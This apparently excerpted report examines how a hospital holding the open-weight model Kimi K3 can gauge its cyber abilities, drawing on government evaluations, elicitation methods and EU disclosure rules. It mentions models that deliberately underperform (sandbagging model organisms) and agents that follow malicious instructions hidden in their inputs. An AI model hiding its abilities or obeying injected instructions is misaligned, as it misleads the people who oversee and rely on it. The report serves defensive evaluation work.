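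Human examples may also teach a strong model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, in which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. An agent trained to imitate those experts might lose this useful habit. But a person can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes, so people may still be able to produce useful demonstrations for a while after models outperform them at normal speed.

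Because the hospital holds K3's weights, it can fine-tune the model in any way it likes and examine its internals, whereas a customer of a closed model can do only what the provider permits. Taylor and colleagues' testers made their clearest progress once they could train the models. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), however, anyone with enough access to change a model's internal signals could also use ordinary fine-tuning, which already brings out hidden abilities. A small holder therefore doesn't lose much if it has nobody who can do the newer and more difficult work of changing those signals.

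A holder may also have permission to train a model but lack the means. The underperforming models in the auditing game had 70 billion parameters, and K3 has 40 times as many. The hospital would have to rent a large cluster of chips to train K3 on even one demonstration. It could run the same experiment far more cheaply on a smaller open model, but that wouldn't show where K3's limit is.

### What one holder's effort shows about another's

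The hospital also needs to know what other people could do with K3. Redwood Research calls this kind of test human-bounding elicitation. The testers stand in for outsiders who might prompt the model, build a scaffold for it or train it further. If the testers have at least as much skill and labour as those outsiders, their best result is a reasonable upper limit on what the outsiders could achieve. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it stands in for.

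A tester's result suggests an upper limit only for particular people, because on the UK AI Security Institute's three measures, a tester may lead in subject knowledge and still trail in elicitation skill or computing power. The hospital knows its own software better than any outsider and has a running copy to test on. If it worked on K3 for a month and still found only 45 flaws, an amateur with the same free scaffold and less computing power would probably not find many more. The firm has better engineers, a larger budget and thousands of examples, so it could find more than 45, as could a criminal group with similar resources.

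No single team can reproduce the work of everyone who might work on an open model, and Redwood Research doubts that even a developer could match the entire research community. But a tester that repeats its tests as methods improve can keep up with attackers who rely on published research, because it can use the same research. If a new test reveals a danger, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict access. Anyone can download K3's weights, so the hospital can only repair its own software.

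The hospital can at least check how good its own testers are. METR suggests running the whole test procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the full score, and Taylor and colleagues have published their models, so other teams can practise on them. If the hospital's staff failed to bring out a known ability, they would have little reason to trust their result for K3. Success would give them only limited reassurance, because the test is fairly easy. Offering a prize to outsiders who beat the hospital's score would be a harder test, provided that some outsiders entered.

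Even with a good upper limit on the number of flaws, the hospital would be exposed. An attacker's version of K3 may find no more flaws than the hospital's but find different ones, and the attacker needs only one that the hospital has missed.

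## Can a less resourced holder rely on tests run by others?

Two governments have tested K3 and published some of the results, so the hospital might save a month of testing by reading them. The institutes that ran the tests mainly wanted to know how dangerous K3 is and how it compares with other models. The UK AI Security Institute points out that measuring danger properly means testing a model at the upper limit of its abilities, but the institutes' published tests of open models haven't done this.

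### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI compared the cyber skills of open and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need someone with more than ten years in the field. AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks, including "The Last Ones".

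AISI reports the results as delays, so an open model that performs about as well as a closed one released four months earlier is four months behind. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested in 2025. The new range understates DeepSeek's delay. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest closed models at hacking.

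CAISI (2026) estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind across five fields, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have inflated its scores, since CAISI reproduced the one it checked, on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The estimates differed mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and V4-Pro trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on the two that used non-public problems.

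CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber tasks and one from six months earlier overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Open model | Source of the estimate | Tests | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
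| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own data | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

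A hospital choosing between open models can use these results, as long as it compares figures from the same tester.

### How hard did the testers try?

AISI acknowledges that it "didn't pursue specific elicitation or optimisations", so its results probably slightly understate what the open models can do. OpenAI also left rival open models untuned in its gpt-oss study. When AISI checked a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. That check didn't cover fine-tuning or a scaffold fitted to each model. AISI also couldn't tell whether models stalled on the simulated networks because they lacked the security skill for the next step or because they couldn't keep a long job on track. A better scaffold might help with the second problem.

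CAISI followed the developer's recommended settings for V4-Pro, but ran the agent tasks in one simple ReAct scaffold and gave every model the same token budget. This makes the comparison fairer, but CAISI did not look for the setup that suits V4-Pro best. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

CAISI's rating scale gives a rough idea of how much better elicitation could change these delays. CAISI rates models and tasks on one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. If a model has rating r and a task has difficulty d, then

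chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI rated V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If this 460-point gap corresponds to the eight-month delay, closed models were gaining about 58 points a month.

Raising a success rate from 45% to 50% equals a gain of about 35 points, or less than three weeks at that pace. Going from 45% to 60%, the difference between the free scaffold and the firm's system in the hospital example, equals about 105 points, or nearly two months. These figures are rough because the rate comes from a mix of fields and the closed models might also gain from extra elicitation.

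AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. An attacker who elicits more than AISI did would shorten the delay. If the hospital subtracts two months to account for this, it should plan for 2 to 5 months rather than 4 to 7. Papadatos of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

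### What the institutes found about K3

AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot had published the weights, but the testing reported so far is narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they report no fine-tuning. They updated the page in August but still call it preliminary. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

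On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more to a defender than the average. The simulated network had no active defenders, but the run shows that K3 can finish such an attack without being tuned for it.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an attack from a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The two GLM-5.2 scores differ by about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so a gap of a few points gives a holder little evidence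 that one model is more capable than another.

For the hospital, the bigger problem is that ExploitBench gives the model the flaw. The hospital wants to know how many unknown flaws K3 can find in its patient-records program, and a model could be good at finding flaws and poor at building attacks, or the reverse.

### Where borrowed results stop applying

Government tests of open models concentrate on hacking and other risks, and on general skill in mathematics, science and programming. These tests don't cover tasks like following a patient's data through a particular hospital's systems. On its *Kimi K3* page, where users can get the model, NVIDIA tells them that they need additional testing on data from their own use.

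The language of a prompt can also change a model's behaviour. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. These results measure political slant rather than ability, but testing only in English would have missed most of the slant.

A holder's copy may also differ from the one the testers ran. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at 8 bits each instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that this hadn't made the model worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. That is reassuring for short questions, but it is weak evidence about runs that last for hours, where small errors could accumulate. A holder that compresses the model further to fit it on cheaper machines would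 need to check again. CAISI also warns that a hosting company's version may give different results, which matters if the hospital rents the model instead of running it.

Even the prompt can change test scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short set of formatting instructions from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without them. GLM-5.2 solved 95% to 99% of those problems, so leaving out the instructions at least doubled its errors. The hospital could copy the instructions for free because CAISI printed them in its report.

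A less resourced holder can rely more on bad results from others' tests than on good ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. A hospital can act on such a warning, for instance by keeping the agent away from incoming email. A model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, but attacks that an automated system adapted to the model sometimes did.

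The choice of models also reflects the testers' priorities, so a holder of a small or unfashionable model may find that nobody has tested it. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". Both are reasons to check CAISI's methods, but its later reports don't appear to hide unwelcome results. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

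Governments also keep some results private. The UK AI Security Institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In June 2026 a US executive order directed security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency may decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites press reports that the White House had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asks the administration to let CAISI keep publishing. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and K3 both came out the following month, so publication hasn't stopped altogether.

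### What developers must test and disclose

Developers know their models best and could test them before release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and keeps the risk of under-elicitation low. The elicitation must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will normally use the model. The appendix lists methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and more run-time computing.

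This standard is demanding for an open-weight model because likely misusers can include groups that train the weights themselves. A developer would therefore have to do something like what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The "state of the art" also keeps changing, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

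The standard covers few of the models a holder might choose. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and its chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b come to at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. By that estimate, even gpt-oss-120b would fall below the threshold.

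The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and IBM, which all publish open-weight models, as signatories, but not Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. The developers of K3, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro therefore haven't promised to follow Appendix 3.2, although the AI Act can still apply to models they offer in the EU.

Even when a developer signs the EU's code of practice, holders may not see its test results. Signatories send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office before release, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material.

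The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The case for similarity rests partly on similar benchmark scores, so a more capable model could look similar to a weaker one if the developer tested it with too little elicitation.

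Few developers go far beyond what the law demands. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four of the practices checked for only one family, and followed none for most.

### Sharing the work

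The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and filtering dangerous material from training data the two most important ways to manage the risks of open models. This ranking reflects its researchers' best guesses. In a full-access audit, the auditors would get the weights and fine-tune the model as an attacker might. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, noted in 2025 that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access. Releasing a model's weights removes those limits, but by then an audit can no longer prevent the release. After release, evaluators are limited mainly by money and staff.

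People publish thousands of modified copies of models, so fine-tuning every one would cost too much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for shared infrastructure to evaluate them, possibly combined with techniques that trace a modified copy back to its original. A hospital with a modified copy of GLM-5.2 could then at least look up tests of the original.

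*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests saving money by starting with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice tests, and stopping if the model's failure is enough to rule out a high risk. That works only if the model failed because it lacks the capability. In *PostTrainBench*, for example, a base model did worse than random guessing because it answered in the wrong format. Before stopping, a tester should at least read some of the wrong answers.

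Shared checklists cost much less. The UK AI Security Institute has published its elicitation protocol and written a list of questions for developers to answer when they release an open model. A small holder can use both, but it still needs an expert who can recognise why a run failed.

Some pooled testing has begun. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes an agreement under which CAISI will support testing when the federal government buys AI for USAi, its shared AI service, so one evaluation could serve many agencies. RAND's *Canary*, a philanthropically funded project with METR, plans to share evaluation methods and results with other researchers. It studies misuse and autonomy in frontier models before release, so it won't help a hospital find out how well K3 reads patient records.

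A holder that wants better performance needs the testers' prompts, scaffolds and training examples more than their scores. Testers have little reason to keep these materials secret for ordinary work. But in hacking and biology, materials that help a hospital could also help an attacker, so public testers have good reason to withhold those the hospital needs most.

Hospitals that use the same patient-records program could avoid some of this problem by testing together in private. If ten of them shared a $48,000 month of testing, each would pay $4,800. The test could also be more precise. If each hospital contributed 25 different flaws to the final test, the margin of error on a 60% score would fall from about 19 percentage points to about 6. A shared list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief, so the hospitals should use flaws that the program's maker has already repaired, and run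 K3 on an old version of the program that still has them.
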